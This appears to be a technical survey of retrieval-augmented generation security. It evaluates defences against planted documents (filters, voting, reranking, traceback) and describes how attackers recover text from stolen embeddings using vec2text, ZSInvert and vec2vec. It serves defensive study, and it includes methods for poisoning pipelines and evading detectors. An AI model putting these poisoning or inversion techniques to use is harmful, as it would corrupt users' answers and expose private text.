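Placing the most similar documents at both ends, as the "lost in the middle" curve suggests, did worse than random order on 2WikiMultiHopQA. AttnRank had the highest average on both datasets, but its lead over reversed order, which puts the most similar document last, was 1.2 points on one and 0.2 on the other. Reversed order won 4 of the 20 comparisons between the two methods. It also had a small advantage in the study by Cuconasu and colleagues, which makes it the first option to try. It needs no extra model calls, and a permutation test will show whether it helps.

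Attention sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed in 2023, adapts the order of documents to each question. It has the model produce one token, adds up the attention from that token to each document, and moves the documents with the most attention to the end of the prompt. It repeats this process, typically five times.

In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one sorting pass is enough if the attention scores are first corrected for position bias. They used prompts of about 28,000 tokens, with one gold document among roughly 166. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two models built on Llama 2 7B.

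| Method | Llama 2 7B, 32K window, instruction-tuned | YaRN Llama 2 7B, 64K window |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One pass | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One pass with correction | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five passes | 95.5 | 70.7 |

The gains are far larger than any from reordering five search results, probably because a gold document among 166 can move much further. For the first model, one pass achieved nearly all the gain. For the second, which strongly favours late text, the correction recovered only 37% of the gap between one pass and five.

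An automated research system ran these experiments and wrote most of the paper. People reviewed the work and confirmed that the results came from code that actually ran. The correction was tuned on the same questions used to test it, so the corrected scores may be too high.

The task also suits attention sorting unusually well, because only one document is relevant to the question. In ordinary search results, a hard distractor or a planted document could attract as much attention as the gold passage and move to the end too. The model must reread the whole prompt on each pass, and sorting requires its attention weights, which commercial APIs generally do not provide.

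## Choosing and judging defences against planted documents

A pipeline's owner can try to stop a planted document when it enters the collection, when the retriever selects passages, when the generator reads them, or after a user reports a bad answer. Every defence relies on assumptions about the attacker, and most make the pipeline slower or its answers less accurate. Published attack success rates (ASRs) seldom reflect these drawbacks, and two evaluations from October 2026 examine what else the rates leave out.

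### Control over who may add documents

The laptop shop could leave its customer forum out of the index. A false post about returns could then not reach the prompt, so the ASR for forum posts would be zero. But the shop would lose the forum's genuine advice, and an employee who can edit the handbook could still plant a passage. A milder option is to index the forum separately and answer policy questions only from the handbook.

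This control depends on the shop knowing who wrote each document and on approved sources staying trustworthy. A web page may change after it passes review, so the pipeline should check each new version it fetches. The control adds almost no computation per question, but it takes staff time and leaves out some content.

Some systems give each source a trust score instead of admitting or excluding it. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tried this in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, but the source label alone identified every planted document in their test data, so they do not count the resulting gains as detection. In a harder test, the attacker would take over an account with a good record.

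### Filtering at retrieval

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposes two defences inside the retriever. RAGPart splits each document into parts, embeds them separately and combines the results, which limits how far one optimised string can raise the document's score. RAGMask hides some of a document's words and treats them as suspicious if hiding them sharply changes the document's similarity to the question.

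Both assume that a planted document ranks highly because of a small part of its text. That fits passages optimised word by word, like those of Zhong and colleagues. A fluent false statement about laptop returns is on topic throughout, so hiding a few words may reveal little. The paper reports a lower ASR across two benchmarks and four retrievers, with little loss on clean questions, though the extra embeddings add computation.

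Other filters inspect the passages after the search. Kumar and Sahaym ran several of them on the same sets of ten candidates and measured how many clean passages each removed. The table gives averages over four collections, with times measured on a CPU alone.

| Filter | What it looks for | Clean passages removed | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Text that GPT-2 finds improbable | 0.3% | 503 ms |
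| RAGuard | Uneven probability within a passage, or unusual similarity to the question | 9.8% | 487 ms |
| RAGDefender | Groups of very similar passages | 5.7% | 19 ms |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Groups of very similar passages | 24.4% | 125 ms |

Removing clean passages lowers accuracy. In the baseline example, the gold passage reaches 80% of prompts and raises the chance of a correct answer by 60 percentage points. If a filter removes 9.8% of gold passages, the gold passage reaches about 72% of prompts, and accuracy falls by 0.8 × 9.8% × 60, or about 4.7 points.

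### Reranking by agreement

GRADA, the reranking defence by Zheng and colleagues, represents the retrieved passages as a network in which similar passages raise one another's rank. A passage that resembles the question but few of the other passages moves down the ranking. Zheng and colleagues report that GRADA reduces the attack success rate by up to 80% on Natural Questions, with little loss of accuracy. It needs no extra answers from the generator.

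It relies on honest passages resembling one another more than they resemble the planted one. Five planted passages with the same false claim could support one another instead. A single planted passage can also be written to resemble the honest ones. Dekel and colleagues found that attacks worked better the closer the planted documents were to the honest ones in embedding space.

### Limiting attention between passages

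Dekel and colleagues' own defence, Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG), changes the generator's attention mask, which controls which tokens can draw on which. Tokens in a passage can draw only on the instructions and on earlier tokens in the same passage. The question and the answer can still draw on everything, so the generator can compare passages when it writes.

SDAG is based on the assumption that part of the harm comes from the planted passage changing how the model represents the legitimate ones. It doesn't stop the generator from basing its answer on the planted passage. Dekel and colleagues report that, with one planted document, SDAG gave a substantially lower ASR than ordinary attention and better results than RAGDefender. With several planted documents, they got the best results by combining SDAG with another defence.

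SDAG adds no model calls, but it lowered accuracy on clean questions until Dekel and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the generator to work with the new attention mask. It also requires control over the mask, which most commercial APIs don't allow.

### Answering from each passage separately and voting

A pipeline can also have the generator answer from each passage alone and then combine the answers, so that a planted passage corrupts only the answer drawn from it. RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) keeps the keywords that occur in enough of the separate answers and builds the final answer from them.

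#### What a vote can guarantee

Suppose ten passages give 7 votes for the right answer, "30 days", 1 for "14 days" and 2 abstentions. If an attacker replaces two of the passages that support "30 days" with ones that support "14 days", the right answer still wins 5 to 3. Replacing three produces a 4 to 4 tie.

With r right votes, w votes for the most popular wrong answer and t replaced passages, the right answer wins if

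$$r-t>w+t,\qquad\text{or}\qquad t<\frac{r-w}{2}$$

Here the number of replacements must be less than (7 − 1)/2 = 3, so the guarantee covers two. The worst case is replacing a passage that produced a right vote, because this removes a right vote and adds a wrong one. Replacing an abstention only adds a wrong vote. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, as long as the same passage always gives the same vote.

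| Right votes | Wrong votes | Abstentions | Replacements the right answer always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The last row describes a handbook that states the returns rule once. Replacing one abstention with a planted passage ties the vote at 1 to 1, and replacing two wins it for the attacker. The remaining passages may all be genuine, but they contain nothing that favours "30 days" over "90 days". Questions that combine facts from two passages have a similar problem, because neither passage gives the answer alone.

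Retrieval may normally return few honest passages that contain the answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) found that, on average, only 31% of the documents retrieved for Natural Questions and 19% of those retrieved for TriviaQA contained the correct answer. With ten passages, that is about three correct votes for Natural Questions, enough to survive one replacement, and about two for TriviaQA, too few to survive any.

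#### ReliabilityRAG

Shen and colleagues use the separate answers to choose passages:

1. The generator answers from each passage alone, and the pipeline drops passages that yield "I don't know".
2. A model trained to recognise contradictions compares every pair of answers.
3. The pipeline finds the largest group of passages whose answers do not contradict one another. If there is a tie, it prefers higher-ranked passages.
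4. The generator writes the final answer from that group.

For ten passages, this takes 11 generator calls and up to 45 comparisons. The search for the largest group takes only milliseconds.

If the contradiction model made no mistakes and fewer than half of the passages were planted, the largest group would contain exactly the honest passages. For an imperfect model, the proof assumes that at most one-fifth of the passages are planted, that the model's error rates are limited and that its errors are independent. The probability of failure then shrinks as the number of passages grows. Both results also assume that the honest passages are relevant to the question.

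Shen and colleagues tested the method by replacing one of ten passages with a planted instruction. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, in per cent, on 500 questions from Natural Questions.

| Method | No attack | Top-ranked passage replaced | Lowest-ranked passage replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

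ReliabilityRAG lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points here, compared with 6.2 for RobustRAG. Kumar and Sahaym's version of the contradiction check did much worse in a test with five planted passages per question and ten candidates. On Natural Questions, it let through 93.5% of planted passages and removed 45.8% of clean ones. The proof didn't apply to this test because the planted passages agreed with one another and could form the largest group. However, an attacker who can plant five documents is the standard case in this literature.

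For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs of documents, favouring higher-ranked ones, and apply the same check to the 20 resulting answers. If planted documents hold a share η of the total weight, a pair is clean with probability (1 − η)². For η = 0.1 this is 81%, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on chance variation, limits the risk of having fewer than half the pairs clean:

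$$e^{-2\times20\times(0.81-0.5)^2}\approx0.021$$

In tests by Shen and colleagues, the first of 50 documents had a weight of about 0.1. But when that document was planted, it entered the selected set for 61.4% of questions with Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, a set of news questions. They note that dropping irrelevant documents gives the planted one a larger share of the weight, so the 2.1% does not apply to most of these questions. The attack success rate was about 22% when the planted document ranked first and 1% when it ranked last.

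#### PRA-RAG

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate generator calls by looking for a majority among embeddings. In the main tests, the method retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It represents each group by its passages' embeddings and selects the group closest to more than half of the others. It then averages the embeddings of that group's passages, giving more weight to those closer to the question.

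The method needs more than half of the groups to be clean. With K passages, groups of size n and ε planted passages, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n}$$

With eight passages in groups of three, more than 28 of the 56 possible groups must be clean. One planted passage leaves 35 clean groups, but two leave only 20. The tests plant "20%" of the passages, which is 1.6 out of 8, so the condition holds only if this was rounded down to one.

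The proof limits how far an attacker can move the selected embedding, but it does not guarantee a correct answer. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. In the shop example, the passages on returns and repairs are 53 degrees apart, so a shift from one subject to the other could stay within a limit of that size.

Tan and colleagues compared several defences against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in per cent.

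| Defence | Mistral 7B: clean accuracy | Mistral 7B: ASR | Vicuna 7B: clean accuracy | Vicuna 7B: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 46 | 67 | 45 |
| RobustRAG | 67 | 9 | 48 | 8 |
| TrustRAG | 65 | 3 | 51 | 6 |
| RAGForensics | 41 | 7 | 60 | 3 |
| PRA-RAG | 60 | 1 | 53 | 1 |

PRA-RAG had the lowest ASR with both models and took 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. Its low ASR depends partly on giving the generator an averaged embedding. When Tan and colleagues passed the selected passages as text, as ordinary pipelines do, the ASR was 9% with Mistral and 4% with Vicuna.

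The defences' effect on clean accuracy varied widely with the generator. RobustRAG gained 6 points with Mistral and lost 19 with Vicuna, while RAGForensics lost 20 with Mistral and 7 with Vicuna. A tester should measure this effect with the generator the pipeline will use.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Traceback begins after somebody reports a wrong answer, so it cannot protect the first victim, but it can protect later users by finding and removing the planted document. It requires that somebody notices the error and that the system kept a record of the prompt. RAGForensics retrieves passages in rounds and has a language model judge which ones are poisoned. RAGOrigin assigns responsibility for a misleading answer to texts in the database.

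Kumar and Sahaym found that both methods had been tested on planted texts containing the targeted question. In RAGOrigin's data, all 500 planted texts contained it word for word and none of the 9,500 clean ones did. Good results on such data may not carry over to planted texts that omit the question.

A simpler approach is to remove passages from the saved prompt and generate the answer again. Dahal and Xiong (2026) did this in *Prevented is Not Protected*, using Llama 3 8B and up to five planted passages per question. On Natural Questions, the model gave an attacker's answer that had not appeared before for 90 of 100 questions, and removing all the planted passages made it disappear again for 87.

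An investigator does not know in advance which passages to remove, and removing them one at a time may not change the answer, because the others can be enough to produce it. In 91 of the 92 outputs that contained the attacker's answer, at least one planted passage produced it alone. Running the generator on each passage separately is therefore more informative, and takes one call per passage.

This check can miss a false answer that depends on both a planted passage and an honest one. Dahal and Xiong designed 311 attacks to work this way. Only 7 worked as intended with Llama 3 8B, producing the attacker's answer when both passages were present but not when either was missing, and none did with Llama 3.1 70B. Such attacks seem hard to carry out, at least by this method.

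### What a low attack success rate can hide

For each question, Dahal and Xiong save answers with and without the defence, both for clean retrieval and for retrieval that includes planted passages. The attacker's target answer, the generator and its settings stay the same across all four answers.

The tests used adapted versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG, with five retrieved passages. This table shows how many of 100 HotpotQA answers contained the target string when the attacker planted one passage per question.

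| Retrieval | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| One planted passage | 60 | 60 |

The 17 in the first row would count as successful attacks under a simple rule, although there was no attack. In the second row, the total stayed at 60 because TrustRAG removed the target string from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. Counting only the removals would make TrustRAG appear to stop a third of the attacks.

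Subtracting the clean results does not solve the problem. Planting a passage added 43 targets without the defence (60 − 17) and 31 with it (60 − 29). The attack seems 12 points weaker only because the defended system produced more target strings on clean retrieval.

#### Mentions and endorsements

Dahal and Xiong read the 40 answers that had changed and confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended answer mentioned the attacker's claim but questioned or rejected it. The string count had therefore made TrustRAG look worse than it was.

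They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the target. By this measure, TrustRAG reduced the count from 35 to 11 on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, the change of scoring reversed the order of the two defences. String matching counted 46 answers containing the target for TrustRAG and 42 for the RobustRAG version, but GPT-4o-mini judged that only 7 and 20 answers, respectively, endorsed it.

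An extra instruction telling the generator to be cautious about unreliable evidence backfired, increasing endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Teams may add such an instruction because it is easy to add, so they should test it like any other defence.

In an audit of 100 outputs, the judge's endorsement decisions matched the human labels in 64 of the 69 cases where it gave a clear yes or no, but its answer was uncertain in another 26. Dahal and Xiong supplied the human labels themselves.

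#### Answers that become vague or lose their evidence

A defence can also lower the ASR by making answers useless. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge could not decide whether the answer was correct in 147 cases with TrustRAG and 80 without a defence. Dahal and Xiong conclude that TrustRAG's effect on clean answers remains unresolved.

Kumar and Sahaym found another explanation when they ran TrustRAG's released first-stage filter on PoisonedRAG's released texts. All five retrieved passages were planted for 86 of 100 questions, and the filter returned no passages for 84. An empty context stops the attack, but the generator must then answer from memory or refuse.

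### Detectors that rank well and decide badly

Many detectors score each passage and remove those that score above a threshold. Researchers often summarise such a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Suppose three planted passages score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and three clean ones score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The AUROC is 1, but a detector that removes passages above 0.5 lets all three planted passages through.

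Kumar and Sahaym produced a milder version of this failure with a detector they had trained. On a medical collection, it caught every planted passage, all of which were much shorter than the clean documents. They then padded the planted passages to normal length with meaningless text. The AUROC was still 0.953, but at its fixed threshold the detector missed 98.6% of the padded passages. The share of planted passages reaching the prompt rose from 0% to 94%.

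A new threshold that removed 5% of clean passages would have reduced the misses to 32.1%, but a defender could set it only after noticing the failure. The detector had learned to treat short length as a sign of poisoning. Without document length as an input, it missed about 3% of the padded passages.

#### Shortcuts in the test data

Published detectors can depend on similar shortcuts. PoisonedRAG's code puts the targeted question at the start of every planted passage, so a filter can do well by finding copied questions. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from the released planted passages for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of them, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, and RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758.

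A detector built for comparison mainly checks whether a passage contains the question. It missed none of the original passages but 88.2% of the edited ones. If a filter does no better than this check, there is no evidence that it recognises anything else about planted text.

Kumar and Sahaym verified that 8 of 21 published evaluations of defences used planted texts containing the question. Another 5 used planted texts with a telltale length or repetition. Of the 21, 12 reported no false-positive rate (the share of clean items wrongly flagged) at the threshold they used. A reader judging a claimed detection rate can therefore ask how the planted texts were made, how many clean passages the detector removed, and whether it still works without such obvious cues.

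Their own study is also limited because it used 40 test questions per collection, mostly re-implemented defences, and newly generated planted texts in three of the four collections.

#### A threshold set for one planted passage

Detectors that look for outliers can fail when the attacker plants more text. Dahal and Xiong tested two that use gaps or spread in the retrieval scores, with thresholds meant to flag 1% of clean questions. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, each detector caught 59 of the 60 outputs that contained the target. With five, neither caught any of the 96 such outputs, probably because planted passages dominated the results and left no unusual gap. A test report should therefore give detection rates for several numbers of planted passages.

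### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of questions under attack, s the share of attacks that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose 1 question in 10,000 is under attack and the detector performs like Dahal and Xiong's in its best case, with s = 59/60 and f = 1%. Out of 1,000,000 questions:

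| | Questions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 100 | 98 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 98 of 10,097 alarms, about 1%, are real. If the assistant refuses to answer at each alarm, about 100 honest users lose their answer for every attack stopped. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. Against five planted passages, the same detector would catch almost nothing and still raise the 9,999 false alarms.

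A detector's threshold may not produce the false-positive rate it was set to give. Kumar and Sahaym set DRS, a detector based on unusual embeddings, to flag 1% of clean passages, but it flagged 10.3%. Testers should measure the rate on clean questions they did not use to set the threshold.

The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If missing a planted passage is ρ times as costly as removing a clean one, the best rule removes a passage when its probability of being planted is at least

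$$\tau=\frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

For ρ = 20, the threshold is about 4.8%. The rule works only if the detector's scores are accurate probabilities. A detector that gives padded attacks a probability near zero will miss them even at this threshold.

Similar arithmetic applies to defences without alarms. Suppose a voting method lowers accuracy by 2 points on clean questions and raises it by 40 points on attacked ones. It increases the number of correct answers only if more than 2/(2 + 40), or 4.8%, of questions are attacked. If the attacker's answer does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even share is 2/(2 + 800), or about 0.25%. A bank's fraud helpline might accept the lower accuracy on clean questions, but a shop that indexes only its own handbook probably should not.

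### Attackers who know the defence

Most published tests use attacks designed before the defence existed. An attacker who knows how the defence works can design a more effective attack, so a low ASR against older attacks is weak evidence of lasting protection.

Kumar and Sahaym let an attacker query their detector repeatedly and revise the planted documents, and 97.7% of the documents then got past it. They therefore do not claim that the detector protects against attacks. The other defences missed between 6.9% and 100% of the same documents, and the one that missed 6.9% also blocked almost every clean passage. The attacker had not adapted the documents to these other defences, so an attack designed for them could do better.

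ReliabilityRAG held up better in a test by its designers. An attack aimed at its contradiction check got the top-ranked planted document into the selected set for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for the ordinary attack. But accuracy did not fall. It was 57.8% under the targeted attack and 55.2% under the ordinary one. The change that helped the document pass the check also made it less persuasive. The test used only one targeted attack, one model and 100 questions, and a different attack might avoid this trade-off.

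Claims about successful evasion need the same scrutiny as claims about defence. In one of Kumar and Sahaym's tests on medical documents, edited passages got past their detector every time, but the retriever returned only 18% of them for the targeted question. At most 18% of the planted passages could therefore reach the prompt, and those would still have to influence the generator's answer.

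## Recovering text from stored embeddings

Someone might copy the laptop shop's vector store with stolen credentials or from an old backup. Many stores keep each passage's text beside its vector, so the intruder could simply read it. Other organisations keep the text on their own servers and send only the vectors to a hosting company, whose database returns the identifiers of the nearest passages. An intruder who copied that database would find lists of numbers but no text.

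Embedding inversion reconstructs a passage's text from its vector. It uses the information that makes the vector useful for search, which preserves much of the passage's meaning. This undermines the assumption behind the second arrangement, that vectors are safe to store because they are not text. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* notes that vectors look like random numbers to the people who handle them.

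The same risk applies to users' questions if the pipeline logs or caches their embeddings. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) gives the example of pupils who mention a relative's illness when asking a homework assistant for help.

### How vec2text guesses and corrects

No formula turns an embedding back into text, but anyone who can use the embedding model can check a guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the stolen vector e. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, therefore treat inversion as a search for the text whose embedding is most similar to e:

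$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x}\ \cos(E(x),e)$$

Trying every text is impossible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ texts of 32 tokens. Their method, vec2text, narrows the search with two trained models:

1. The first model writes a guess from the stolen vector alone.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that produced the stolen vector.
3. The second model receives both vectors, the difference between them and the text of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
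4. The attacker repeats the second and third steps, up to 50 times in the original experiments.

In the shop's two-dimensional example, suppose the stolen vector is (0.6, 0.8), from the passage on returns, and the first guess is a sentence about repairs whose vector is (1, 0). Subtracting the guess's vector from the stolen one gives (−0.4, 0.8). The second model can use this difference as a direction in which to change the text, which it could not get from the guess alone.

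Morris and colleagues illustrate the process with a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist. The first guess already gave his name correctly.

| Round | Cosine with the target | Date of birth in the guess | Birthplace in the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen |

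The third guess differed from the original only by a comma. The second guess had the same rounded cosine as the third, but its date and town were wrong. A high cosine is therefore weak evidence that every detail is correct. A cosine of exactly 1 is much stronger evidence, because two different texts rarely have the same embedding. The attacker can calculate the cosine without seeing the original.

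Vec2text had its strongest result on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open embedding model, where it reconstructed 92.0% of the passages exactly. Its first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction raised the rate to 40.6%, and adding beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in each round, raised it to 92.0%. In a separate comparison without beam search, 50 rounds recovered 52.0% of texts when the second model received each guess's embedding as well as its text, but only 4.2% when it received just the text.

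The method also recovered the full name from 89% of short clinical notes, although it reconstructed only 26% of the notes exactly. Other researchers had inserted invented names into the anonymised records. Each note was cut to 32 tokens and contained at least one name, which made the test favourable to the attacker.

An attacker with some technical skill can train a model to recover text from embeddings at low cost. Morris and colleagues trained their models for GTR-base embeddings on 5 million passages, and their slowest model took about two days to train on four GPUs. Embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens each through OpenAI's API cost $35 at 2023 prices.

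### What the reproduction confirmed

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiments with the inversion models that the original team released. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly with 50 rounds and beam search.

| Embedding model | Length of text | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0 | 94.0 |
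| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | about 32 tokens | 60.9 | 4.8 |

The two sets of results agree closely in the first two rows. For the third row, the original team used an inversion model trained on 32-token texts and never released it. Seputis and colleagues had to use the one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, so their 4.8% neither confirms nor refutes the original 60.9%.

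Inversion models reportedly work best on texts of the length they were trained on. Length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the model trained on 128-token texts almost perfectly reconstructed Quora questions, which average only 16 tokens. The questions were complete, whereas the 32-token texts were longer passages cut off partway. Perhaps the model had seldom seen text that ended mid-passage.

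The reproduction supports the claim that the released models work as described. Seputis and colleagues did not train their own models, so the reproduction does not test whether another team could train equally good ones.

The method also recovered some passwords from a 2015 leak, in a test of 1,000 at each level of strength. The model for ada-002 recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium and 4% of the hard, while the model for GTR-base recovered none. Each password was embedded alone, which is unusual in a document collection, and a password in a longer passage would probably be harder to recover. But the result shows that inversion does not require text with a clear meaning.

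### What an attacker needs

Later methods are designed to require less from the attacker besides the stolen vector. Their results are not directly comparable because the researchers used different texts and measures of success.

#### Texts paired with their vectors

GEIA, a 2023 method by Li, Xu and Song, trains a language model to write a sentence directly from its embedding, without then correcting the result. When Morris and colleagues tested this approach on their 32-token passages, it recovered none exactly. Its token F1 was 47 out of 100, compared with 99 for Vec2text. Token F1 combines the share of the reconstruction's tokens that occur in the original with the share of the original's tokens that occur in the reconstruction.

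*ALGEN* (2025) lists the training data as 100,000 samples for GEIA and 1 to 5 million for vec2text, and describes both as leaked data. This overstates the obstacle when the embedding model is public, because anyone who can query the model can embed public text to create their own training pairs of text and embeddings. Leaked pairs matter mainly when the attacker cannot use the model.

ALGEN's own method needs far less data. The attacker trains a generator to produce text from the vectors of their own embedding model, then fits a linear map that converts the victim's vectors into that model's space. Raelijohn and colleagues say the attack requires queries to the victim's embedding model and a small number of leaked vectors, but not the texts behind them. The queries would let the attacker embed the same texts with both models and fit the map to the resulting pairs.

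*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), or TEIA, describes an attack that does not require querying the victim's embedding model. The attacker uses a small leaked set of text-embedding pairs to train an imitation of that model, then works on the imitation. Reconstruction was poor in absolute terms. Raelijohn and colleagues cite its ROUGE-L scores, which measure the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. With an OpenAI embedding model, TEIA scored 0.22 on one set of sentences and 0.13 on a set of news texts, while a reimplementation of GEIA scored 0.14 and 0.06.

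#### Queries to the embedding model

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced ZSInvert, which needs no inversion model specific to the embedding model under attack. An ordinary language model proposes next words, and the program keeps the partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the stolen vector. It then prompts the language model for variations on the best result and searches again. A small correction model combines the attempts. It was trained once, on reconstructions from a single embedding model, and also improved the results for three others.

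For 32-token web passages, the reconstructions had a token F1 between 50 and 60 with all four embedding models. One passage said that removing a 45-foot tree costs about $450, and its reconstruction had different wording but the same height and price.

ZSInvert is more convenient for inverting a few vectors than a whole store. In the main test, its search kept 30 partial texts and considered 30 next tokens for each, which gives 900 candidates per token. If each candidate needs one query, a 32-token text takes about 29,000 queries per round and 260,000 over nine rounds. By this estimate, an attacker who wants more than about 20 passages of this length would send fewer queries by training vec2text on 5 million pairs. At the reported 90 seconds per passage on one GPU, inverting a store of 100,000 passages would take 104 days.

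Zero2Text, a 2026 method by Kim and colleagues, also needs queries but no leaked data or prior training. According to Raelijohn and colleagues, a language model proposes sentences, and the program scores them using a continually updated linear map between the attacker's embedding space and the victim's.

#### Finding out which model to query

All these query-based methods require the attacker to know which embedding model the victim uses. Raelijohn and colleagues tested whether an outsider can identify the model from search results. The attacker sends a question to the victim's system, runs the same question on a copy of the collection with each candidate model, and rules out every candidate that returns a different set of passages.

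Of 7,433 automatically generated questions, 1,249 were each enough to distinguish all 13 open models when three results were returned per question, and 4,547 were enough with five results. Random strings of letters also worked, even in a complete RAG system whose generator refused to answer them, because the system still displayed the retrieved passages. A reranker made some of these strings less useful but did not stop the attack.

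The attack works only if the collection is public, the system shows which passages it retrieved, and the victim's model is on the attacker's list. The study included no closed models and did not vary how the system divides documents into passages. If the victim's passages differ from the attacker's copy, the attacker could rule out the correct model because it returns different results. An attacker may not need this method, since product documentation or a configuration file stolen along with the vectors may name the model.

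#### Only a collection of vectors

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that works without knowing or querying the victim's model. It translates vectors from the unknown model into the space of a known one, where the attacker can use existing inversion tools. It has no texts paired with the unknown vectors, so it relies on similarities in how different models arrange texts by meaning.

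Let F₁ translate from the unknown model to the known one and F₂ translate back. The training imposes several conditions. Translated vectors must be hard to distinguish from genuine vectors of the known model, and the similarities between passages should survive translation. A round trip should also return the original vector:

$$F_2(F_1(u))\approx u$$

In one test, 91% of translated vectors had the correct match as their nearest neighbour among 8,192 candidates. Removing either the similarity condition or the round-trip condition reduced that share to 0%.

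The method needs many vectors. In a similar test, this share was 92% with 1 million vectors from the unknown model, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. The laptop shop's handbook would probably produce too few, but a large company's archive could produce enough. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues had to train several versions and choose the best.

Translation was less reliable for text unlike the training data. On medical records, the share of correct matches ranged from 1% to 60% when the two models were built on different underlying networks. It reached 100% for one pair built on the same network, but vectors from one of those models already partly worked in the other without translation.

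To test for leaks, Jha and colleagues applied ZSInvert to the translated vectors of 50 Enron emails. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed information about as many as 80% of the emails. The reconstruction of one email about an expense report mentioned an upcoming expense statement.

This table compares the methods with reported results on either text recovery or identification of the model.

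| Method | What the attacker needs besides any stolen vectors | Text | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEIA | Texts paired with their vectors | 32 tokens, Wikipedia | Exact match; token F1 | 0%; 47 |
| Vec2text | Pairs and queries | 32 tokens, Wikipedia | Exact match; token F1 | 92%; 99 |
| Vec2text | Pairs and queries | About 81 tokens, web passages | Exact match; token F1 | 8%; 84 |
| ZSInvert | Queries | 32 tokens, web passages | Token F1 | 50–60 |
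| ZSInvert | Queries | First 32 tokens of emails | Model judge finds any leak | 82–92% |
| Vec2vec with ZSInvert | Many vectors from the unknown model, and a different embedding model | 50 emails | Model judge finds any leak | Up to 80% |
| Embedding inference attack | Visible search results, a copy of the collection and a list of candidate models | None recovered | Questions that distinguish all 13 models | 1,249 of 7,433 |

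### Commercial embedding models

The original vec2text experiments used embedding models that are now old. Elaasar and Lopes (*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, 2026) adapted the published code to two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and compared them with GTR-base. They trained new inversion models for all three on about 8.8 million web passages.

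The tests used 800 texts of each of five types, each text 60 to 80 characters long, or roughly a dozen words. The program made at most five corrections and did not use beam search. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Type of text | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
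| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

The OpenAI model had the highest rate for every type of text. Elaasar and Lopes warn against treating this as a privacy ranking, because a different attack might order the models differently. The OpenAI model's vectors are also the longest of the three, but the results don't show that longer vectors leak more, because the models also differ in training and in how well they suit this attack.

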